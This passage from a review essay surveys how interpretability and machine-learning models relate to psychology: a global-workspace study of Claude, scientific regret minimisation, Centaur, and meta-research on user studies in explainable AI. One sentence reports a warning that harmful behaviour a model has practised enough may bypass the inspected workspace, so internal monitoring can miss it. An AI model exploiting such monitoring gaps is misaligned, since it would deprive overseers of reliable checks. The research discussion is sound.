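By Budding and Zednik's standard, the J-space is much better for intervening than for predicting. The researchers can change many of the model's conclusions in a chosen direction, but they say they can't predict which tasks will depend on the J-space. Most of the evidence also comes from a company studying its own models. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection that Anthropic invited, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on a model with public parameters.

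In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache welcome the results but list several differences from the brain. One concerns what they call ignition, in which brain activity jumps to one of two states when a picture is only just visible, and the person either sees it or doesn't. The Anthropic researchers had not tested for this in the first draft of their paper. After discussing it with Dehaene and Naccache, they gave the model a blend of two country names in varying proportions. Activity in the early layers followed the proportions, but from a little over a third of the way through the network, it switched sharply from one country to the other. This looks something like ignition, but it doesn't show that ideas compete for space as they do in the brain.

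The J-space can hold about 25 words at once, whereas most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. The difference may be smaller than it seems, because many of the words belong together and form perhaps six separate ideas. The brain also keeps a thought going by passing signals round in loops, whereas activity in a language model passes through the layers in one direction. The model can return to a thought only through the text and the activity it stored while processing earlier parts of that text. Dehaene and Naccache add that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations.

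According to their theory, being conscious of something just means that it has entered the workspace. Many philosophers disagree, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences. Researchers can use the theory to explain what the model does without settling that question.

Dehaene and Naccache also suggested tests that psychologists use on people, and one of these produced a new result. The model read about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then had to name either the country this implied or a different one. Removing "France" from the early part of the workspace hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but when the model had to name a different country, it failed to avoid France about five times as often. The early representation seems necessary for holding back an obvious answer, much as the front of the brain is in people.

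The bank's engineers could use the same methods to look for signs of an applicant's neighbourhood inside a language model that assesses loans. If they found any, they could replace them and see whether the recommendation changed. If they found none, the model might still be using the neighbourhood. Gurnee and colleagues warn that harmful behaviour a model has practised enough may become automatic and bypass the J-space, just as the task of continuing a Spanish passage does. The engineers would still have to change the postcodes and check whether the scores changed.

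## Machine-learning models used to explain human behaviour

Researchers can also study people by explaining a neural network. If a network trained on many human choices predicts new ones better than a psychological theory does, people's behaviour is more predictable than the theory suggested. A psychologist who works out what the network has learned may be able to improve the theory.

Such an explanation may misdescribe the network. It may also describe the network correctly but fail to explain human behaviour, because the network predicts what people do without capturing what causes them to do it.

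### Correcting a theory towards a model

Suppose 50 people choose between two options and 62% pick option A. A simple theory predicts 50%, and a flexible model trained on thousands of other choices predicts 70%. With so few people, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the true share could easily be 70%, and the sample doesn't rule out 50%. If the flexible model has done well on other new problems, its 70% is probably the best estimate, because it uses evidence from many similar choices. A psychologist should therefore assume that the theory's prediction is about 20 points too low, rather than the 12 observed in the sample, and look for what draws people to A.

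Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, turned this idea into a general method. The name comes from "regret" in machine learning, and the method penalises a theory only for errors it could have avoided. Let *f* be the true pattern of behaviour, *g* the theory and *y* the data, which equal *f* plus random noise with variance *σ*². Then

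average (*y* − *g*)² = average (*f* − *g*)² + *σ*²

The psychologist wants to know *f* − *g*, but the noise gets in the way. It is worst for the largest errors, which she would naturally examine first, because among thousands of problems a few will have very unusual samples. If she replaces the data with the flexible model's predictions, *m*, she gets

average (*m* − *g*)² = average (*f* − *g*)² + average [2(*f* − *g*)(*m* − *f*) + (*m* − *f*)²]

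The extra term now depends on the flexible model's errors, which shrink as the model gets more training data. With a large enough dataset, the model therefore becomes a better guide than the data. Nobody knows *f*, so Agrawal and colleagues couldn't check this directly. They assumed the dataset was large enough once the flexible model predicted choices better than the theory.

### Criminals, children and dogs

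They tried the method on the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a driverless car should save. They used about 15 million choices between two groups of pedestrians. Their starting theory gave each type of character a value, added up the values on each side, and included penalties for making the car swerve and for pedestrians crossing illegally. If the totals are *v*₁ and *v*₂, the theory predicts that a person will save the first group with probability e^(*v*₁) / (e^(*v*₁) + e^(*v*₂)). This theory predicted 75.6% of decisions correctly, and a neural network predicted 76.8%.

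The theory disagreed most with the data on a dilemma in which a car was heading for four people, with a dog and three cats on the other side. According to the records, 99.4% of 649 participants chose to kill the people. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% did. A difference that large can't be due to chance, so the records were presumably faulty. The theory predicted 12% and the network 17%, so a psychologist who compared the theory with the network would not have wasted time on this case.

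The largest disagreements with the network were more useful. They involved a person crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal crossing legally on the other side. Most participants swerved to save the person. The theory often predicted the opposite, because the two penalties together outweighed the difference in value between a person and an animal. The researchers therefore added a rule that people come before animals. After four rounds of such changes, the theory matched the network's accuracy of 76.8%, and anyone could read its rules and their weights. Even a table of what most people chose in each dilemma would have been right only 80.4% of the time.

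A search through millions of decisions can turn up meaningless patterns, so Agrawal and colleagues tested three of their findings on about 2,000 new participants:

- People saved criminals from being killed instead of a dog 11 to 28 percentage points less often than they saved other people.
- They were more forgiving of a child who crossed illegally alone than of a child who did so with an adult. Three of the four differences that the researchers had predicted were significant.
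- When there was no crossing signal, they treated a pedestrian in the car's path almost as if he were crossing illegally, but only if he was the one they valued less. For example, they did this to a man when the alternative was to kill a woman.

### Choosing between gambles

Agrawal and colleagues fixed the form of their theory and added rules by hand. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues instead used neural networks to fill in parts of a theory. They collected people's choices between pairs of gambles in 9,831 problems, over 30 times as many as in the largest previous dataset.

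Many people would take a certain $8 over a 50% chance of $20, even though the gamble is worth $10 on average. Expected utility theory explains this by assuming that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. If the utility of an amount is its square root, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × √20, or about 2.24, while the certain $8 has a utility of about 2.83. Prospect theory adds that people also distort probabilities, for example by giving too much weight to small ones. Economists usually pick a formula for the utility curve, *u*(*x*), and for the distortion of probability, *π*(*p*), where *x* is an amount and *p* its probability. Peterson and colleagues instead had networks learn both curves from the data.

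| Theory | Value of a gamble | Majority choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Σ *u*(*x*) *p* | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | Σ *u*(*x*) *π*(*p*) | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | As above, but *u* and *π* depend on both gambles | 84.15% |
| Unrestricted network | No fixed formula | 84.81% |

The learned utility curve looked much like the ones economists had proposed. The unrestricted network predicted choices better mainly because it let the value of one gamble depend on the other, which neither classic theory allows. Peterson and colleagues looked for the problems where the theories' predictions were worst relative to this network's. In some, every outcome of one gamble was better than every outcome of the other, while others involved a choice between a likely loss and great uncertainty.

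They then built the mixture of theories, which has two utility curves and two probability curves. One utility curve treats gains and losses alike, and the other gives losses more weight. The theory combines the curves in proportions that depend on the two gambles, and treats a gamble that is worse in every way as a separate case. A reader can see that people weigh losses more heavily in some problems than in others. But neural networks set the proportions, so part of the theory remains hard to interpret.

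When datasets were as small as earlier ones, the classic theories predicted behaviour better than the networks did. Psychologists may have kept their theories simple partly because they had too little data to support more complicated ones.

*Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) offers a more readable alternative, using a computer search to find short formulas that fit the same data. The search rediscovered expected utility and prospect theory. Its version of prospect theory predicted 82.4% of majority choices, about the same as the version with learned curves. The best formula counts only the advantages each gamble has over the other.

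However, the choices may partly reflect how Peterson and colleagues collected them. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, found that networks trained on these online choices predicted laboratory choices badly, and that networks trained on laboratory choices predicted the online ones badly. They used SHAP, which divides a model's output among its inputs, to find where the two kinds of network disagreed. The main difference was that online participants chose more evenly between the gambles even when one was clearly better. The researchers suspected that some of these participants were guessing. Adding guessing and other random errors to a network trained on laboratory data accounted for more than half of the discrepancy.

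Scientific regret minimisation wouldn't remove this problem. Suppose that a fifth of participants guess and the rest choose option A 75% of the time. However much data it had, a flexible model would correctly predict that participants choose A 70% of the time (0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 50%). A psychologist who revised her theory to predict 70% would be including the guessers in her account of how people weigh the options.

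### Networks with a few units

Large networks predict well but are hard to understand, so Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) used very small ones in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*. Their recurrent networks often had just one to four units, each holding one number in memory that the network updates after each choice and its outcome.

In one task, two monkeys made 15,500 choices between two options. One option was rewarded 70% of the time and the other 30%, and these probabilities swapped without warning. The researchers also used data from rats and mice, and from three tasks that each had roughly 900 to 2,000 human participants. They compared the networks with more than 30 classical models for the animals and more than ten for people, testing every model on choices that were not used to train it. In every task, the networks predicted choices better than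 classical models that had as many changing variables as the networks had units, though the researchers say that some of the improvements were modest.

The networks have little memory but many adjustable parameters. A network with one or two units has 40 to 80 parameters, while the classical models have 2 to 10. The networks therefore needed between 500 and 3,000 choices from an individual before they outperformed the classical models. People had each made only 150 to 200 choices, so the researchers first trained a large network on everyone's choices and then trained a small one to imitate its predictions for each person. The best networks for modelling people had 5 to 20 units.

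A single graph can show everything a one-unit network does. The horizontal axis is the animal's current preference, log(*P*(left)/*P*(right)), which is zero when the animal is indifferent. The vertical axis is how much that preference changes after each combination of choice and reward. The graph for one monkey mostly looked like that of a simple learner that raises the value of rewarded actions, but some features fitted none of the classical models. For example, the monkey's learning rate depended on how strong its preference already was.

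Ji-An and colleagues found another pattern in networks with two units. Suppose a monkey values the left option at 0.6 and the right at 0.3 (invented figures), picks left and gets nothing. In the usual theory, the value of left falls towards zero, so after enough failures the monkey would prefer right. In the network, it falls only towards 0.3, the value of right, so the monkey would become indifferent between the two. When the researchers added this rule to a classical model, the model predicted the monkey's choices almost as well as the network did, which is good evidence that they had interpreted the network correctly.

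They used the same kind of graph to study an artificial agent that had learned a similar task through reinforcement learning. Earlier researchers had thought the agent planned ahead using a model of the task, but its graph looked more like that of a learner that uses Bayes' rule to infer which option is currently better.

### Programs written by a language model

In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) searched for theories in the form of computer programs. They adapted FunSearch, a system that combines a language model with an evolutionary search. The language model writes programs that predict a subject's next choice, and the search keeps the more successful ones as material for new programs. The data came from humans and two other species learning from rewards in a standard task. For each species, the resulting programs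 predicted behaviour better than the best existing cognitive models.

A program is easier to understand than a network because a psychologist can read it line by line, see which quantities it stores and delete a step to find out whether it matters. But a search that rewards only accuracy may produce programs too complicated to understand. In *Can LLMs be used to discover interpretable models* (2025), a social media thread about the work, Castro describes a trade-off between accuracy and readability. The researchers chose their final programs mostly for accuracy, but other psychologists could pick simpler ones that predict slightly less well. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, a preprint from May 2026, describes another automatic method, DataDIVER, which is meant to reduce the human effort needed to get new ideas from behavioural data.

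Language models can also propose explanations in words. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) describes models trained to reason about people's choices between gambles. Their chains of thought mentioned prospect theory in 113 problems, and many other ideas, such as choice overload, much less often. These explanations are weaker evidence than Castro and colleagues' programs, because a language model can name prospect theory without using it to make its prediction, whereas a program's prediction is the result of the steps written in it.

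### Centaur

The theories so far each cover one kind of task. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a language model meant to predict what people will do in any experiment that can be described in words. The researchers started with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and trained it on Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices. They wrote out each person's session as text, including the instructions, every choice and any feedback. They left Llama's own parameters unchanged and trained a small number of new ones, equal to 0.15% of the total, to predict only the participants' responses.

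For the main test, the researchers held back the data from a tenth of the participants in each experiment. They scored models by the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability a model gave to the person's actual response, so lower scores are better. They also tested on experiments that weren't in the training data.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
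| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

In the first row, Centaur gave people's responses a typical probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the cognitive models. It did better than the cognitive models in all but one experiment. The comparison may exaggerate its advantage, because Centaur could adapt to each person using their earlier choices, while the researchers fitted each cognitive model with a single set of parameters for everybody.

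The new story in the second row replaced the spaceships in the training data with magic carpets. In the third row, guessing equally among three options would score about 1.10, so the cognitive model was hardly better than guessing. The logic questions came from the entrance exam for American law schools. Centaur predicted the answers to these better than Llama did, but if the experiment kept the exam's usual five options, equal guesses would score about 1.61, so Centaur still didn't predict them well.

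Binz and colleagues also let Centaur do some experiments by itself, feeding its choices back to it. In one, a choice between two sources of reward, it earned 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored the less certain option about as much as they did. Centaur's internal activity also predicted brain scans better than Llama's did, although the researchers hadn't trained it on any brain data. They present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind, and say that the model still has to be turned into one.

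### Using Centaur to improve a theory

They also showed how Centaur could help psychologists who have too little data to train a flexible model of their own. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts liked them. Some experts were more reliable than others. The researchers asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. Its proposed explanation was that people pick the product that more experts like, and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie.

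This rule fitted better than the three strategies in the original study, but much worse than Centaur. The rule scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5 on a measure that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. The researchers then applied scientific regret minimisation, with Centaur as the flexible model. In all the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule missed, people had picked the product with fewer votes because a more reliable expert liked it.

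The researchers therefore replaced the two steps with a weighted average of two strategies. Suppose only the best expert likes product A, while the third and fourth best like product B. If votes are counted equally, B wins 2 to 1. A strategy that mostly follows the best expert weights the four experts 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so A scores 1 and B scores 0.375. If a person gives 70% of the weight to the best-expert strategy and 30% to counting votes, A scores 1 and B scores 0.86, so she chooses A. The new theory scored 71.7, as good as Centaur, and fits in one line.

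The evidence for this theory is limited. The experiment had fewer than 100 participants, and the researchers used only those they had held back from Centaur's training, presumably fewer than ten. They judged the theory by how well it fit choices people had already made, whereas Agrawal and colleagues tested their findings on new participants.

### Prediction without a theory

In their reply, *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues regard Psych-101 as a valuable resource but dispute what Centaur contributes to a theory of the mind. Yang and colleagues' objection to explaining one black box with another also applies to Centaur, because nobody can interpret its roughly 70 billion parameters.

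The best answer to this in Binz and colleagues' paper is the product experiment, where the explanation was a short formula that Centaur only helped them find. Centaur can be useful in this way without being a theory, but then its success in predicting choices is no reason to think it works like a mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical concerns about treating a match in behaviour as a sign of shared mechanisms. Two of Marr's cash registers, for example, can give the same totals by different procedures.

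Bowers's group also tested Centaur directly. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times were very different from people's. The memory result counts against the claim that Centaur can simulate behaviour in any experiment that words can describe, because a memory test is easy to describe. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur predicted response times well, but they did so by fitting an equation that linked people's times to how uncertain Centaur was about each choice. This doesn't show that Centaur would produce human response times itself.

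If Centaur lacks human limits on memory, it may predict people's choices by some shortcut. For example, people often repeat their previous choice, so a model could do well in many experiments by predicting that they will do so, without using the instructions. Researchers can check for such shortcuts by changing the instructions so that people would respond differently, while leaving the earlier choices in the transcript unchanged. A model that still made the same predictions would be relying on the choices alone. It would also be a poor guide for scientific regret minimisation, because psychologists would be revising their theories to match a shortcut.

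Shortcuts matter even more if psychologists want to replace participants with simulated ones, for example to try out an experiment before running it. Musslick (2025) compares what a reliable simulator could do for psychology with what AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, has done for chemistry. Such a simulator has to do more than predict one choice at a time. Suppose people repeat their previous choice 80% of the time. A model that always predicts a repeat will be right 80% of the time if it is given each real choice before predicting the next. If it has to simulate a whole session, it will produce the same choice every time, which hardly anyone would do. Binz and colleagues' simulations are therefore stronger evidence than their prediction scores, but they report simulations for only three kinds of experiment.

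## How much each field reads and uses the other

SafeLimit, CoAX and Centaur all draw on both fields, but they may be unusual. To find out, reviewers have counted how many explainable AI papers report tests on people and how many AI papers cite psychology. Their results differ widely, mostly because they counted different things.

### Below one per cent

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report the lowest figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched the Scopus database for papers with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract, and found 18,254. Only 253 of these also contained phrases that suggest tests on people, such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". The researchers read the 253, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 reported some kind of human study, which is 0.7% of the 18,254. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory,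 where the team works, that they had expected 30% or 40%.

Nobody read the other 18,001 papers, so the result depends heavily on the choice of search phrases. The search looked for "human", "user" or a similar word just before a word such as "experiment", "test" or "interview". It did not include "user study", "participants" or "questionnaire", so it would have missed abstracts that used only those terms, as well as abstracts that didn't mention the experiment. The 0.7% is therefore a minimum. Suh and colleagues point out that even if ten times as many papers had reported tests, the share would be only 7%, but they did not measure how many their search missed.

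Other reviewers have found more user studies. Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, had collected 206 by July 2022. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analysed 607 papers with user studies. If all 607 were among Suh's 18,254, they would make up 3.3% of the total.

Which papers are counted matters as much as the search phrases. A hydrologist who uses SHAP to see which measurements predict floods may write "explainable AI" in her abstract, but she is the only person the explanation is for. Suh and colleagues accept that papers like hers may not need to test explanations on people, and assume that these papers are a small minority. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (Sokol and Vogt, 2024) proposes evaluating the technical parts of an explanation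 separately from the parts that users see. On this view, researchers could test a faster way to calculate SHAP weights without participants, but would need participants to test a display of the weights for loan officers.

Earlier reviewers read smaller sets of papers and mostly found higher shares. The table also includes *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026), for which Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues used a language model to read papers from three machine-learning conferences.

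| Review | Papers examined | Share with tests on people |
|---|---|---|
| Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) | 23 from one workshop | None |
| Wells and Bednarz (2021) | 25 on reinforcement learning | 32% |
| Nauta and colleagues (2023) | 300 from leading AI conferences | About 20% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 from three conferences | 11% |
| Suh and colleagues, papers with human terms | 237 | 54% |
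| Suh and colleagues, all papers | 18,254 | At least 0.7% |

The 54% is too high for the whole field, because the search terms picked out papers likely to include a test. The 11% and 20% are more useful, since the reviewers checked every paper in their sets, though the 11% is approximate. Moshkovitz and colleagues had the language model answer 20 questions about each paper. They checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88%, but a sample that small would typically include only one or two answers about user studies.

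Most papers at the leading AI conferences therefore seem to contain no test on people. The share of papers in the wider literature that report such tests is still unknown, but reading a random sample of 300 of the 18,001 papers would give a good estimate. If 10% of the sample reported tests, the standard error would be less than two percentage points.

### User studies without a comparison

According to Pičulin and colleagues, most of the user studies in the 607 papers they examined lack reproducibility, a discussion of limitations, a comparison with a baseline, or placebo explanations. The studies' participants and settings also bear little resemblance to the real users and settings the explanations are meant for. Without a baseline, explanations can look more useful than they are, as they would have in the SafeLimit experiment.

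Suh and colleagues noticed similar weaknesses in the 128 papers they examined. Thirteen did not report how many people took part. Many studies used students in place of doctors or pilots, and some relied on two or three experts. Some simply asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare it with an explanation that contained grammatical errors, a test almost any method would pass.

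### Western participants, general conclusions

Peters and Carman checked where the participants in their 206 studies came from. In 99 of the studies, the researchers didn't report even a country or region. Of the other 107 studies, 87 had only Western participants, nine had only non-Western participants and 11 had both.

This could matter because people in different cultures may explain things differently. In several psychological studies, Americans explained behaviour mainly by a person's beliefs, attitudes or character, while participants from India, Korea, Saudi Arabia and China more often cited social norms or circumstances. An explanation based on circumstances might, for example, attribute a bank robbery to the robber's economic hardship. The preference for simple explanations may also vary by culture. In one study, Malaysian participants preferred more detailed explanations of indeterminate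 situations, while Americans preferred simpler ones.

In 183 of the 206 studies, the explanations described the inner workings of the AI system, often in phrases such as "the classifier thinks". Only seven considered outside factors such as social rules, and none compared people's reactions to the two kinds of explanation. Peters and Carman acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that culture affects how people respond to these explanations. It may not, since the psychological studies were about human behaviour rather than AI systems. "You missed a payment" counts as an internal explanation here because the system used that fact, but it describes the applicant's record rather than anyone's beliefs or character.

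There is clearer evidence that researchers generalise without discussing cultural differences. In 75 of the 107 studies that gave a location, they drew at least one conclusion about people or users in general, and 63 of those 75 had only Western participants. One example is the SafeLimit paper, whose abstract says that users "understand" explanations about features with a few fixed values more readily than explanations about continuous ones. Peters and Carman would prefer the past tense, "understood". Since one sentence in the present tense was enough to count as a general conclusion, the figure of 75 partly reflects writing style. But in 193 of the full set of 206 papers, the researchers gave no sign of having considered cultural differences. Only two of the 34 literature reviews that Peters and Carman checked mentioned where participants came from.

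### Who cites whom

In 2017, Tim Miller, Piers Howe and Liz Sonenberg checked the 23 papers from that year's workshop on explainable AI at a major AI conference. Suh and colleagues report that only four cited relevant social science, and only one built a model on it. Miller and his colleagues called their check a light scan of the literature, and 23 workshop papers are too few to represent a field.

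Miller's later review of the social sciences became well known, but researchers who cite an argument don't always act on it. Suh and colleagues found that 11 of their 253 papers cited the 2017 check. Researchers had tested their explanations on people in six of those 11, about the same proportion as in the other papers.

In 2019, Morgan Frank and colleagues studied AI as a whole, using citation records that go back to 1950. Early AI researchers often cited philosophy, while modern ones mostly cite computer science and mathematics. Social scientists, in turn, had not increased their citations of AI research in proportion to its growth.

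Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give more recent figures in *The Incomplete Bridge*. Of 25,843 papers from seven AI publication venues, mostly from 2023 and 2024, 3,962 mentioned language models in the title or abstract. About a quarter of those (1,006) cited at least one psychology paper. The true share may be higher, because the researchers excluded any cited work that their database classed as both psychology and computer science, which could include a good deal of cognitive science.

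The kind of psychology cited matters too. Four of the ten most cited papers are about measurement, including Jacob Cohen's 1960 paper on how far two raters agree beyond chance, which uses the same formula as error consistency. An AI researcher may cite Cohen only because two assistants labelled her data, without using any theory of how people think. Three of the other six are about theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want.

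### Borrowed words and borrowed tests

Researchers who cite work from the other field can also misunderstand it. Jiang and colleagues give the example of "attention", which psychologists usually use to mean selecting some information and ignoring the rest, while machine-learning researchers use it for the weighting of earlier words in a language model. If a machine-learning researcher reports that a model "attends to" a missed payment, they are describing a weight, but a psychologist might conclude that the model noticed the payment and ignored other things.

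Jiang and colleagues also warn against treating varied output as evidence of human creativity, and against applying theories of human motivation to AI without considering how development and experience shape motivation in people.

Using psychological tests on language models raises a similar problem. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) criticises researchers who claim to measure a model's personality, theory of mind or moral reasoning without first showing that their tests measure these traits and abilities in a model. Suppose people who agree with "I worry a lot" on a questionnaire also tend to agree with similar statements and to avoid risks. Those connections are part of the evidence that the questionnaire measures anxiety. A researcher can't assume that they also hold for a model that writes "I am anxious". She would have to check whether the model's answers are consistent with one another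 and predict its behaviour in other tasks.

### Evidence and opinion about the causes

Many researchers blame the time and expense of experiments. Moshkovitz and colleagues say that user studies are slower and more expensive than tests on computers, but call this anecdotal. In AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023), researchers who worked with specialists in online fraud and in matching papers to peer reviewers report that their user studies were time-consuming.

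Money and time probably aren't the only reasons user studies are less common at machine-learning conferences than at human-computer interaction conferences. Researchers in human-computer interaction have to pay participants too, and the SafeLimit prediction test took each participant about 28 minutes online. Suh and colleagues add that machine-learning researchers already accept benchmarks that took a long time to assemble.

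Another proposed cause is that conferences reward new methods. Of the 617 papers in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, 77% proposed one. The survey doesn't include rejected papers, so it can't show whether reviewers preferred new methods or authors submitted little else. Srinivas (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, recalls organising a 2023 workshop specifically for practical applications, which received surprisingly few papers about them. Reviewers can't have been the only cause of that shortage, but researchers who expect their careers to depend on new methods may have had no other work to submit.

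The evidence about speed is weaker. About a quarter of the papers in Suh and colleagues' search were preprints, which researchers can post before peer review. That fits the idea that people in a fast-moving field skip slow experiments, but Suh and colleagues did not compare how often preprints and published papers included such experiments. Frank and colleagues suggested that AI's specialised conferences and its growing share of company research make the work harder for outsiders to follow. They found that social scientists were especially unlikely to cite such research, but this correlation does not prove a cause.

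There is some direct evidence that different meanings of "explanation" play a part. Among the papers without human tests, Suh and colleagues found some whose authors said their method didn't need such tests because it was explainable by design. This makes sense if an explanation is an algorithm's output, but not if the recipient has to understand it. Suh and colleagues don't report how many authors argued this way.

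Some users of explainability methods may also not know how to test an explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used these methods, and 15 said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Only four had run a user study. Eight had either assumed their explanations were faithful to the model or not evaluated whether they were.

In their position paper *On the importance of experimental psychology for explainable artificial intelligence*, Wong, Schaeken and Vennekens urge AI researchers to invite psychologists to help with testing. They give a useful precedent from the world wars, when psychologists investigated why people made mistakes with military equipment. One cause was noise in aircraft, and the psychologist Stanley Stevens worked with Leo Beranek on better microphones and earphones. The military had an obvious reason to pay for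 this research. A company that sells explanations may have less reason to, because it might not learn that customers have misunderstood them.

### Methods before foundations

Moshkovitz and colleagues believe a more basic problem is that explainable AI researchers have developed methods faster than the foundations needed to use them reliably. Only 11% of the papers they surveyed formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve. Their 34 respondents had used 40 methods, often with little guidance on how to choose between them.

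Of the 617 papers, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but there are several ways to test it. For a saliency map, researchers can replace the model's parameters with random numbers and check whether the map changes, or alter the highlighted pixels and check whether the model's output changes. A method can pass one test and fail the other, so two researchers can reach opposite conclusions about whether the same map is faithful.

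Counterfactual explanations are one of the paper's better examples because they have a clear objective, which is to find the smallest change that would alter the decision. Researchers still need to state what the recipient should be able to do, because a faithful counterfactual may be of no use to her.

To reduce the cost of experiments, Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest automatic measures that researchers have first checked against people's performance. For example, a bank might test whether loan officers catch more of the network's mistakes when an explanation mentions fewer features. If they do, its engineers could use the number of features as a rough guide in later work on the same task. This check is a sensible response to Buçinca and colleagues' warning that substitute tasks can mislead, but only if the engineers repeat it when the task changes.

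One objection is that useful methods often come before theory, as they did in deep learning. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning researchers could see their accuracy improving, while explainability researchers have no equally clear sign of progress. The reply is fair, although 26 of their 34 respondents said the methods had helped them at least moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people who liked the methods may have been more likely to respond.

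The criticism also applies to only part of the field, because Moshkovitz and colleagues mostly exempt research that studies the inside of networks for scientific understanding rather than to help users. But 19% of the papers in their survey were about mechanistic interpretability, and some of those presumably had this aim. The total used to calculate the low share of user studies therefore includes papers that may not have needed one.

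### Methods or insights

In *How cognitive science can contribute to AI*, Andrew Lampinen argues that cognitive science has been most useful as training in how to study a complicated system, and that specific discoveries about how the mind works have helped less. This training includes designing experiments, ruling out other explanations and looking beyond average scores.

One of Lampinen's examples is work by Stephanie Chan, who has a doctorate in computational neuroscience. She wanted to know why language models can learn a new task from examples in a prompt, when their developers had not specifically trained them to do so. She suspected two properties of ordinary language. A few words are very common and a great many are rare, roughly according to

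frequency ∝ 1 / rank^*α*

where *α* is close to 1 in most languages, so the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common one. Words also come in bursts. A rare name that appears once in a document is likely to appear again soon.

A model can memorise the common items, but there are too many rare ones to memorise, so it does better if it can learn about them from the text in front of it. Chan trained models from scratch on artificial data in which she could vary the two properties. Together, the properties were enough to produce this ability to learn from the text. The balance between remembering common items and learning new ones was best when *α* was about 1.

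The example supports Lampinen's view, since the result depended mostly on Chan's controlled data. But Chan's hypothesis came from what linguists already knew about language, so she needed findings as well as methods. Lampinen's experiments on learning from explanations also began with a finding, that explaining helps people learn. Lampinen is also describing personal experience, mostly with research into how AI systems learn. A designer who writes explanations for loan applicants may have more use for specific findings, such as people's tendency to overrate their own understanding.

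Jiang and colleagues' citation counts fit Lampinen's view fairly well, because many of the most cited psychology papers are about measurement. Even the papers on theory of mind may owe some of their popularity to their methods. One of them, by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner, introduced the false-belief task that researchers later gave to GPT-4. Citation counts can't show whether AI researchers cite these papers for their theories or only for their tests.
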